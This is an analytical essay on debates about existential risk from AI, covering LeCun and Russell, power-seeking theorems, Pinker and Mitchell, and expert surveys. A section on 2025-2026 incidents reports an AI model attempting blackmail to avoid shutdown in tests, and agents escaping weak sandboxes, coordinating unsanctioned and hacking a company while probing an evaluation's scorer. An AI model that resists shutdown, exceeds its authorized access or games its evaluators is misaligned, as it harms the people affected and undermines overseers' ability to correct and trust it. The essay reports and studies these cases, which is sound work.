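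Russell's better example of failed correction was the fossil-fuel industry. LeCun had claimed that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell answered that nobody had designed corporations to cause climate change, which many people consider an existential or near-existential threat. He said the companies had begun planning for global warming five decades earlier and outwitted everyone who tried to stop them. If climate change is that serious, the example refutes LeCun's general claim. It is weaker evidence about software, because companies consist of people who already want money and influence.

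LeCun also compared AI with corporations, but he found the comparison reassuring. Societies have used laws to shape the behavior of powerful organizations for millennia, and he expected machines to be much easier to control because engineers can modify their objectives directly. He admitted that laws occasionally fail to control corporations and governments, and called this a more immediate existential threat than AI, which somewhat weakens the comparison as a reason to think superintelligence can be controlled.

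LeCun also thought the discussion was premature, because essentially no AI system in 2019 was autonomous. Engineers trained a system in advance, and it then carried out its task without pursuing the objective any further. Until someone had even the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, he wrote, the debaters were "arguing about the sex of angels". Russell replied that we can see that achieving a bad objective more effectively is a problem without knowing how a future system will do it.

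Bengio thought the disagreement came down to whether people could handle misalignment, which he considered uncertain but reasonable to hope for. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success while Russell was not. On that reading, they differed partly over how much risk to accept, though neither side had given a number. Bengio also worried that a single greedy or foolish person might release a dangerous system without safeguards, a risk the others had mostly ignored.

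LeCun ended by listing points on which they perhaps agreed. Nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to change a machine's objectives, and must do so whenever bad effects appear. People should also be able to train parts of those objectives through simple interaction, as they do with children. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could modify.

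Bengio replied that more capable agents can more easily exploit flaws in their objectives and do more damage as a result, so people have less time to react. This was a central point of disagreement, and nobody in the thread changed their mind about it. At the time, Bengio still thought such machines were not imminent. He later became much more alarmed and opposed LeCun at the 2023 Munk Debate.

### Counting reward functions

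Alexander Turner was working on a mathematical theory of instrumental convergence when the thread appeared, and he later called the debate confused. He thought the participants should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is the best way for a machine to pursue its objective, given an environment and some beliefs about what that objective might be.

Turner and colleagues published theorems on this question in 2021. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, explains them and criticizes their use in arguments about existential risk. In a simplified example, an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. If three different rewards are assigned to these three states in every possible way, the highest reward is in the room in two-thirds of the cases. In those cases, an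 agent that cares about the long run does better by avoiding shutdown. If the room had 99 states, the share would be 99%.

The general theorem compares two actions that lead to separate regions. If the futures open to the agent in one region include a copy of those in the other, then for any initial assignment of rewards, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favor the region with more options as favor the other. Turner and colleagues also conjectured that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

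Thorstad objects that this method treats designers as if they assigned rewards blindly. Someone who meets an old lady could help, insult, mug or murder her. Most ways of rearranging the moral values of these four acts would rank something other than helping highest, but that gives no reason to expect a decent person to attack her.

He also shows that the count depends on how the modeler divides up the world. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 98 states and the room still has two, the share of reward functions that put the highest reward in the room, and so favor staying active, falls from 67% to 2%, even though an agent counting sheep is as harmless as one that is switched off.

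A defender of the theorems could say that a sophisticated agent would value all the Dreamland states alike. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but it means that counting states is not enough and that one has to ask what the agent values. If the defender instead accepts that most agents would enter Dreamland, then designers could deal with the threat by telling AI systems about Dreamland.

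His other main objection is that the theorems don't by themselves show that AI would permanently disempower humanity. That takes further argument, which Turner and colleagues largely leave as conjecture. "Power" in the theorems means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent can have that without controlling anybody. The theorems even allow for an agent that shuts itself down because it values shutdown most.

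Thorstad makes similar objections to an older model, which Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published in 2015. In it, a superintelligent agent moves resources between regions of the universe. If the agent would gain more by using a region's resources elsewhere than anything that happens in that region could matter to it, leaving the region alone is never its best plan. The same reasoning applies to the coffee robot's penalty, on a smaller scale. Thorstad replies that designers could give the region where humans live a very high weight.

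These objections show that the theorems do not supply the probability Turner wanted the debaters to discuss. But the theorems still suggest that designers may have to take care to give a system the objective they intend. A commenter on *Fetch The Coffee!* imagined a proof that typing random characters into a certain computer could well make it explode. Promising never to type at random would not be enough, because you would want to know what causes the explosion before typing anything. Finding out how often trained systems miss the objective their designers intended requires experiments.

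### What AI agents did in 2025 and 2026

LeCun's complaint that no AI system was autonomous was fair in 2019. By 2026, companies were running agents that used software tools for long stretches, and some of them did things nobody had authorized.

Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude, in some of the company's test scenarios, tried to blackmail the engineers overseeing it to avoid being shut down. The result shows that a model can behave this way, but invented scenarios are a poor guide to how often it would do so in ordinary use.

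In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. The agents were exceeding their authorized scope, which is different from resisting shutdown.

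In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio attributes these behaviors to how companies train their models. Engineers first train a model to imitate human writing, which is full of people trying to survive and control their circumstances. They then use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely, so the model acts as if it were still pursuing rewards. He thinks instrumental convergence adds to the problem. He expects the misbehavior to become more severe as models improve, unless companies change how they train them.

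LeCun thinks engineers are at fault for the incidents, which he called totally preventable. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain agents.

LeCun's and Bengio's explanations are compatible. An agent that does what people ask, without malice but by means they never wanted, closely resembles Russell's coffee robot. LeCun may be right that better sandboxes would have prevented the attack. But he dismissed the danger in 2019 because he thought nobody able to build such powerful machines would be foolish enough to leave out the safeguards, and by his own account one of the leading AI companies built very bad safeguards.

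The two causes that Bengio names are harder to separate. A blackmail attempt could be a means to an assigned goal or an imitation of stories about machines that fight to survive. Researchers could test this by varying whether the task would still be finished after a shutdown. If another system would finish it, an agent that resists only for the sake of the task should stop resisting, while one imitating such stories might continue. The answer matters for LeCun's position because a better objective would help more with resistance that serves a goal than with imitation.

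### Whether AI should have goals at all

LeCun and Bengio drew nearly opposite lessons about design. Bengio's research program, Scientist AI, aims to build AI that understands the world but has no preferences about what happens in it. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) compares such a system to the laws of physics, which yield predictions without favoring any outcome. Its training data would distinguish verified facts from people's claims, so that users could ask what the system takes to be true instead of what a person would say.

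Bengio argued for prediction without goals at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. LeCun disagreed with the premise, arguing that no system can do anything useful without an objective. The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces what appears to be the full text of his reply. He agrees with Bengio that large language models are intrinsically unsafe, but thinks this is because they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. He wants AI systems built so that they can only fulfill the goals people give them, within fixed safety guardrails.

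This develops his 2019 answer. He had already told TIME that engineers could hard-wire such guardrails, and that designing them was somewhat like writing laws for people. In the coffee problem, a hard-wired guardrail works like an infinite penalty. It solves the problem of the 10,000 cups because no reward can outweigh it, but it leaves the problem of the kitchen door unsolved because the penalty doesn't apply to actions the rule fails to cover.

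LeCun's claim that a useful system needs an objective depends partly on what counts as an objective. Engineers would train Bengio's predictor to be accurate, which is an objective, but a system can aim at accuracy without favoring one future over another. The more serious difficulty is that customers want agents that get things done. Bengio admitted to the podcaster Robert Wiblin that he could have explained this part of the idea better. In the short term, he said, a predictor without goals could act as a safeguard on agents that have them. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and the company could block the action if that probability was too high.

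Such a guard might stop the robot from locking the kitchen door even if nobody had thought to forbid it, because it would estimate the consequences of an action instead of checking a list of banned actions. But its estimates would have to be accurate even for unfamiliar actions that a very capable agent might find. When LeCun proposed in 2019 that one AI system could set another's objectives, Bengio warned him that the learned critics researchers already used tended to be biased, and the guard in Bengio's own proposal could be biased too.

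## Whether an intelligent machine would misread its instructions or want to dominate: psychologists and cognitive scientists

LeCun and Russell argued about the objectives engineers would give a machine, while several psychologists and cognitive scientists have objected that people who fear AI misunderstand intelligence itself. The best known is Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard. He argues that the drive to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so a designed machine need not have it. He also argues that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to understand what people meant, so it would not cause a disaster by taking an instruction too literally.

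These claims are hard to reconcile. The claim about dominance treats goals as separate from intelligence, but the claim about instructions seems to require intelligence to come with the goal of doing what people meant.

### The drive to dominate

Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) reprints a comment, probably from the 2014 discussion of Lanier's talk, in which Pinker asks why superhumanly intelligent robots would want to depose their masters or massacre bystanders. *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (Pinker, 2015) gives his full argument. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". In his view, people connect intelligence with conquest because humans evolved both through natural selection, which is competitive. He accuses AI pessimists of projecting an "alpha-male psychology" onto machines,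 and says few of them imagine AI developing along female lines, able to solve problems but with no wish to annihilate anyone.

Pinker repeated the argument in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, the source of the Popular Science article *We're told to fear robots*. He wrote that a designed AI could just as easily think like the shmoos of an old comic strip, which use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. LeCun and Zador made much the same case about dominance a year later.

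Pinker is right that intelligence does not imply a will to power, but few of his opponents say it does. In a 2020 debate with Pinker, Russell called that view a straw man and said he knew of no serious thinker on existential risk who held it. The usual argument is instrumental convergence, which holds that a system pursuing almost any goal would have reason to preserve itself, even without a desire for power. Pinker's answer is that an intelligent system need not put its own survival first. His iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet, and a bee that stings dies for its colony.

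The iPhone is a poor example because it makes no plans. The bee, whose death helps the colony, refutes the claim that every goal-directed system must preserve itself at all costs, but not instrumental convergence, which holds only that an agent has reason to survive when surviving helps with its goal.

### Knowing what people meant

Pinker also rejects AI scenarios modeled on the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. In these scenarios, a machine told to control the water level behind a dam floods a town, or one told to make people happy puts them all on dopamine drips. Pinker calls them self-refuting. They assume that designers gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and that a machine able to rewire brains could not understand a simple request. He says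 that a robot would respond to "Kill the light" by shooting it only in a television comedy. He argues that balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker intends are part of intelligence, not extras that engineers might forget to add.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who opposed Bengio at the 2023 Munk Debate, has made a similar argument about common sense. She had debated Russell on the Munk Debates podcast in February 2021. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), the motion was that the pursuit of true AI is one of today's great existential risks. Russell used the Midas story and, as the Computing Community Consortium reports, said that AI needs a new foundation and that nobody knows how long we have to build one.

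According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, Mitchell replied that a machine that used up all the energy in the universe to finish a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so it would not deserve to be called truly intelligent.

Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "intelligent". If the word includes behaving as people would wish, then Mitchell's machine is not intelligent, but it would still burn up the universe. Russell had made this point to Pinker the year before, and proposed replacing the word with "superoptimizer", meaning a machine that is extremely good at achieving whatever objective it has.

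Mitchell's deeper argument does not depend on the definition. In "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think" (2021), she wrote that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea that pure rationality can be separated from the emotions and cultural biases that shape people's objectives. If she is right, a machine could not acquire human common sense without also acquiring something like human values. That would count against the orthogonality thesis, which Pinker accepts and describes as a fancy name for David Hume's distinction between reason and the passions. He and Mitchell reach the same conclusion from nearly opposite premises. The weakness in her argument is that the evidence comes from humans, who get both reason and values from evolution and upbringing. Pinker considers it a mistake to infer from our species that intelligence and dominance go together, and the same caution applies to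 inferring that intelligence and decency do.

The main objection to both of them, which a commenter raised against *Fetch The Coffee!*, is that understanding an instruction differs from being motivated to follow it. A tax adviser may know exactly what a legislature meant by a law and use that knowledge to get around it. Pinker's comedy robot can't work out what people meant, while the dangerous machine in Russell's examples lacks the goal of acting on it. The agent that put a bucket over its head did so because its reward depended on seeing few dry tomato plants, and a better understanding of gardening would have given it no reason to take the bucket off.

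In his 2013 essay "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care", Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued that designers have to set a machine's goal while it is still too simple to understand an explanation of what they want. By the time it could understand, it might already have a different goal and no reason to adopt theirs.

These arguments show that a machine could understand a request without caring about it, but not that it would. Engineers who build a machine to interpret requests normally build it to carry them out too, and customers would not keep one that understood them and did something else. How reliably training produces machines that do both is an empirical question, so it can't be settled by the Midas story or the definition of intelligence.

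### Whether ordinary engineering is enough

Pinker and Russell discussed this on a podcast in June 2020 and agreed more than their reputations would suggest (Future of Life Institute, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential*, 2020). Pinker granted that a superoptimizer with a single goal would be a menace, and that he had perhaps overestimated the common sense of AI researchers. Russell said he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy us. He expected early warnings, after which people would either restrict further development or learn to make AI safe. But he thought this would happen only if researchers talked openly about how their designs could fail.

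Pinker thought engineers' ordinary habits would be enough. Engineers don't design a car only to get from A to B as fast as possible, he argued, but also give it brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He quoted Russell's own remark that civil engineers just call their work building bridges, rather than building "bridges that don't fall down."

Russell answered that the number of goals is irrelevant. Any list of goals, however long, amounts to one ranking of possible futures, and people will always leave something off the list. Nobody would think to include the color of the sky, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. A powerful optimizer will tend to push anything missing from the list to an extreme whenever that helps it achieve the listed goals.

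Suppose a machine has 100 units of resources to divide between two things people want, but its designers mention only one of them. It will spend all 100 units on that one. People lose some variety if the two things are concerts and films, but they die if the two are food and drinking water. One omission from a list of a thousand can therefore be fatal, but only if people cannot live without the missing item and the machine controls its supply.

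Pinker mostly replied that the frightening stories all involve a single goal, which did not answer Russell's point about lists. He put more weight on testing a system thoroughly before giving it control. Russell recalled that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still missed a fault in its arithmetic. Testing a superintelligent machine would be harder, because engineers would have to check its effects on the whole world as well as its calculations. The Pentium is good evidence that testing misses things, but people found that fault and replaced the chips, while Russell is worried about a fault that people can't fix afterwards.

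Pinker's best argument in the conversation was that the same complexity would also limit the machine. If engineers can't foresee everything it might do, it can't foresee how billions of people will react, and it would have to learn about the world through experiments that take time. This is a strong reason to doubt stories in which a machine's plan works flawlessly the first time, but the machine would only need to plan better than its opponents.

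Russell again used the fossil-fuel industry as an example of something that outwitted humanity while pursuing a bad objective. Pinker's simpler explanation was that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage. He is probably right about fossil fuels, but his explanation also describes how a profitable technology can do worldwide harm despite its engineers' safety practices.

Pinker and Russell both used nuclear power as a warning but drew opposite lessons. Pinker said that exaggerated fear had deprived the world of a clean source of energy, and that fear of AI could do similar harm. Russell said that the nuclear industry had insisted nothing could go wrong, and that the Chernobyl accident then shrank it by a factor of ten or more. Both accounts could be true, since complacency can lead to an accident, which can then cause excessive fear. The comparison doesn't show which mistake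 AI researchers were closer to making in 2020.

Pinker also objected to multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm. By that reasoning, he said, we should take steps against the evolution of toxic killer gerbils. Russell replied that if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding such gerbils, it would be sensible to ask whether they should. That answers the example, and Russell's own case did not rest on the multiplication alone. Pinker's objection still applies to any case that does, as Bostrom's arithmetic about future lives can.

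### Whether "superintelligence" means anything

Pinker also doubts that the kind of AI people fear could exist. In February 2018 he said on a podcast that Elon Musk would stop building self-driving cars if he were serious about the threat from AI (NYU Stern, *Elon Musk Fires Back at Harvard Psychologist Steven Pinker Over the Future*, 2018). Musk replied on Twitter that if "even Pinker" could not tell narrow AI, such as a car's, from general AI with a million times more computing power and an "open-ended utility function", humanity was in deep trouble (Morris, *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard’s Steven Pinker Over Comments Dismissing the Threat*, 2018).

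Musk's distinction answers the charge of hypocrisy, because a person can build one kind of system and fear another, but it does not show that general AI is possible. Pinker replied that general AI did not exist and was probably an incoherent concept, a sloppy extrapolation from the differences among people. The forum user C C reposts his reply in *Steven Pinker Interview + Could robots be counselors?*.

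Pinker defended this view in June 2022 against Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing who was starting a year of work on AI safety at OpenAI. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) contains essays by both. Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. In his example, a basketball strategy that is intelligent for a team that wants to win is stupid for one that wants to lose. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and that engineers will produce only "better and better gadgets".

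Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of superintelligence and offered an example instead. He imagined an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later, whereas Einstein needed about eleven years to get that far. He then added sped-up versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, with thousands of copies of each. Ordinary people would have little intellectual work left except to understand the results and put them into practice. If the mind is a kind of computation, as Pinker believes, then such a system could exist, because someone could in principle simulate the brains, and whether anyone will build one is an engineering question.

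Pinker answered that in many areas "Einstein was no Einstein". In the early 1950s, Einstein thought that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself, and a faster Einstein would only have said so sooner. Pinker added that speed helps little in the search for scientific theories, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra unit of complexity doubles the number of theories, a search that runs a thousand times faster gets only about ten units further. Aaronson had a good reply: the simulated Einstein would not search blindly, because it is assumed to have the real Einstein's talent for finding the right theories. Pinker had a stronger argument when he made Kelly's point that experiments would not run any faster, but a society of sped-up scientists could still out-think everyone else.

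The exchange resumed in July, after the writer Sarah Constantin pointed out that Pinker defends the use of *g*, the general factor that psychologists extract from people's scores on different intelligence tests. She asked why, if *g* is real, we shouldn't imagine something with more of it than any human has. Pinker's answer, given in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson, 2022), compares *g* to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. The rating is useful because cars with better engines often have better suspension too, but it doesn't show how an engine works or how to build a supercar. This is a convincing reason not to forecast AI by extrapolating IQ.

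Pinker then compared "superintelligence" to "superpower". Anyone can define Superman's powers and would recognize them on sight, he said, but we will almost certainly never meet Superman. Aaronson noticed that Pinker had earlier seemed to be making a different claim, that superintelligence was an incoherent idea, like a square circle. If it is instead a coherent idea that can't be realized, like a perpetual motion machine, which physics rules out, then Pinker needs to say what rules out superintelligence. Aaronson thought the human brain was unlikely to be the upper limit on intelligence, because the width of the birth canal and the supply of energy had restricted its size, and evolution had not optimized it for subjects such as number theory.

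This was progress because it turned a dispute about meaning into one about what engineers can build. Aaronson then asked whether Pinker thought such machines were thousands of years away, or might come this century but would still be mere tools. Someone who chooses the distant date is disputing premise 1, while anyone who expects only tools has to explain why a machine that does everything important better than people would stay under their control.

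### What language models did to both sides

In 2020 Pinker and Russell agreed that deep learning was reaching its limits. Pinker complained that asking Siri for music players without a camera would bring up a list of players with discussions of their cameras. Russell expected machines to understand language in a simplified way within the decade, but thought this would require combining deep learning with older symbolic methods. He said he just smiled when people proposed to exceed human intelligence by making deep learning systems a thousand times larger.

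Pinker wrote in June 2022 that nobody used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs because it was not set up to deal with intentions. He admitted that such models had already refuted his intuitions about what training on that scale could do. ChatGPT came out five months later, and people now routinely use language models for both tasks.

Mitchell has continued to collect examples of AI failures. *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, by Mitchell and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, transcribes their public conversation at Princeton. One of her examples was ChatGPT's response to a request for a picture of a room without an elephant. It produced a picture with an elephant and assured her there was none. Narayanan explained that the chatbot was separate from the image generator and could not see the picture. The failure is therefore better evidence of how engineers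 had connected the two programs than of whether the chatbot understood "without". In a column for *Science* in March 2025, Mitchell asked whether the newer "reasoning" models really reason or only imitate the reasoning in their training text.

Despite such failures, language models have made the literal-minded genie much less believable. A current model can easily explain why people who ask for happiness do not want a dopamine drip. Bensinger's point about timing also fits these systems badly, because companies first train a model on an enormous amount of human writing, which gives it a good grasp of what people mean by "helpful" before they train it to be helpful. Designers can state a goal in ordinary English and leave much of the interpretation to the model. This is a substantial point in favor of Pinker and Mitchell, and it weakens the examples Russell relied on in both debates.

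A system can still understand what people want without caring about it, and in some ways language models make this easier to see. A model that can write a sincere apology can write a fraudulent one just as well, and its further training and the request affect which it tends to write. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were capable enough to break into a company's systems, so they could probably have worked out, if asked, that their operators would object. If so, a better grasp of human wishes would not have prevented the attack.

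Language models also weaken Pinker's claim about dominance, for a reason he and Russell did not debate. Pinker assumed that engineers would design AI from scratch, so it would not inherit the passions of an evolved primate. But language models learn from text written by humans, who have those passions, and Bengio gives this as one cause of the recent misbehavior of AI agents. Imitated ambition may be shallow, and further training may remove it. Still, a machine can acquire something like an alpha-male psychology without evolving, so Pinker can no longer infer that a machine lacks one just because people built it.

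Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how children learn, thinks both sides are asking the wrong question. In "Large AI models are cultural and social technologies", published in *Science* in March 2025, she, Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that it is a mistake to treat such models as intelligent agents. On this view, asking whether a language model wants power makes no more sense than asking whether a library does. The four compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that many others have gathered.

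Gopnik contrasts this with the way children find things out for themselves. In experiments she published with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy in 2023, participants had to choose an object for drawing a circle when they had no compass. The options included a ruler, which is closely associated with a compass, and a teapot with a round base, which would work. Children chose better than most of the models the researchers tested.

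Gopnik's account describes question-answering chatbots fairly well. It is less convincing for the agents that companies now supply with tools and leave to work on a task for hours, because these can take actions that a library cannot, such as breaking into servers. Such agents may still be cultural technologies in Gopnik's sense, since they draw mostly on human writing. But that category is less reassuring than the comparison with a library suggests, because it also includes markets and bureaucracies, which have often done serious harm that nobody in them intended.

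## What AI experts believe, and whether it settles anything: the 2016 dispute and later surveys

People who can't judge these arguments for themselves may reasonably ask what most AI experts think. In September 2016, Oren Etzioni answered in an MIT Technology Review article headlined "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". Etzioni had been a member of the 2009 Asilomar panel and now ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. He complained that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* relied on surveys of researchers for its predicted dates, and he offered a survey of his own.

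### Etzioni's question and the reply

Etzioni surveyed the fellows of AAAI, senior researchers whom the association honors for their contributions to the field. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought we would achieve it. Eighty fellows, or 41%, replied.

| Answer | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
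| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The last two rows add up to 92.5%, and he concluded that few experts believe AI is a threat to humanity. This assumes that a danger more than 25 years away is no threat, but he had not asked the fellows whether they agreed. The quarter who answered "never" reject premise 1, so their answers support his headline. The other 67.5% said only that they expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years.

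One of them was Stuart Russell, who was surprised to find himself counted among those who weren't worried. In November, he and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that the same data would have supported the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". They added that by Etzioni's logic, we should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

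They also compared his results with an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, who had asked highly cited AI researchers by what date human-level AI would have a 50% chance of arriving. More than half gave a date over 25 years away. Most of the fellows Etzioni surveyed chose "more than 25 years" for superintelligence, which would presumably take longer still, so the two surveys agreed about dates.

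Müller and Bostrom had also asked about harm, which Etzioni had not. More than half of respondents saw at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Dafoe and Russell present this as the evidence Etzioni should have collected. It is more relevant to the dispute than a predicted arrival date, but "on balance bad" includes outcomes far milder than an existential catastrophe, so the 15% is not an estimate of existential risk.

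Most importantly, they argued that Bostrom's case does not depend on an early arrival. He had written that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was near, so a survey showing that most experts expect a late arrival can't refute him.

In his response, which the magazine printed below theirs, Etzioni did not defend the inference that superintelligence poses no threat if it is far off. He apologized for having quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He also said that all three wanted to assess the risk with data and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. FHI, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, where Dafoe was a research associate, called the response constructive.

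Etzioni could have made a better argument from the same data by claiming, as Andrew Ng does, that useful work on such a distant problem has to wait. He would then have needed evidence about what preparation can achieve and how long it takes.

### One respondent, two answers

Suppose that in 2016 one of the fellows gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2041 and a 70% chance of arriving by 2100. She also put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10% if it arrived. She would have chosen "more than 25 years", and Etzioni would have counted her as seeing no threat. Yet her estimates imply a 1% risk of catastrophe by 2041 and a 7% risk by 2100.

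A colleague was certain that superintelligence would arrive in 2035 but put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%. His forecast looks more alarming than hers, although his risk estimate is seventy times lower.

The arrival date can still affect the risk. If the first fellow thought that extra years of safety research would halve the danger from any arrival after 2041, her estimate for 2100 would fall from 7% to 4%. Calculating that requires her opinion about the research as well as her date.

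### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run four surveys since 2016 that ask AI researchers separately about AI timelines and AI's dangers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They contacted everyone they could reach who had published at six leading venues in 2022, and about 15%, or 2,778 people, took part. Each participant was randomly assigned one of three questions about extinction.

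| What the researchers estimated in 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. If five people answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%, the median would be 5% and the mean 16.2%, as in the first row. A journalist who quotes the mean instead of the median can therefore make the field look three times as worried.

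The median in the second row is twice that in the first, as it was in 2022, but it should not be higher at all. A catastrophe that people cause by failing to control AI is one kind of catastrophe from AI, so it can't be more probable than all kinds together. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. A difference between 5% and 10% in these surveys is not a precise measurement.

Wording affected the dates even more. The 2023 forecasts implied a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every *occupation* by 2116. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the 69-year gap.

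A different experiment, by Ezra Karger and colleagues, suggests that people's risk estimates might depend almost entirely on the format. College graduates gave estimates nearly a million times lower when they were shown examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace, in *FAQ*, a 2025 reply to critics of the surveys, doubts that AI researchers type 5% when they mean one in a million, because 0% or 1% would be the natural choice. She adds that the researchers who have thought most about the subject give similar or somewhat higher figures. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows how these researchers would answer in the other format.

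Critics also worry that people who fear AI were more likely to take part. Grace answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, since they had no obvious reason to join out of concern.

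This makes a large bias unlikely, though 85% of those invited did not take part. At least 41% of participants put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more, whichever question they received. If no nonparticipant would have given such an estimate, the share among all those invited would be about 6%. That assumption is extreme, and more than a thousand published AI researchers still gave such an estimate. Grace argues that the surveys are useful partly because they disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

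### The wave published in 2026

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, about 10% of nearly 20,000 invited researchers responded, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. On the question in the first row of the table, the median rose from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

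Concern has probably grown, but it has not doubled. The median exaggerates the change because people answer in round numbers. When slightly fewer than half of them say 10% or more, the median can be 5%, and it jumps to 10% once slightly more than half do. In the new wave, 51% said 10% or more across the three questions, compared with 41% to 51% in 2023, depending on the question.

Researchers now give a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. Etzioni's "foreseeable horizon" of 25 years ends in 2041, one year before the researchers' middle estimate for something close to superintelligence. Anyone who was reassured in 2016 by how far away it seemed now has much less reason to be.

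Researchers who give a substantial chance of catastrophe do not necessarily rank it first among their worries. Portfolio reports that 83% thought AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk, though Grace points out that just 4% of those invited took part. The results are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about things that are already happening.

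The researchers also disagreed about what to do. When asked which pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current speed.

### Tools and agents

These surveys show how much experts disagree but do little to explain why. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people about nine statements. Most were academics, and all had at least some graduate training or work experience in machine learning. About 10% of those emailed replied.

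The answers formed two clusters. People in one thought that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, that we can always turn them off if they behave badly, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the other expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wanted researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. The two groups disagreed largely about premise 4, on resistance to correction, which LeCun and Russell had argued about in 2019.

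About 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth of the sample must therefore have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention, but the 78% cannot all be counted on the concerned side of the debate.

Only 21% of respondents said they knew instrumental convergence, the usual argument for premise 4, well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. Field reports the 21% as everyone who had heard of the idea, which makes the result look more striking than it is. Familiarity with the term was still low for an idea so central to the argument.

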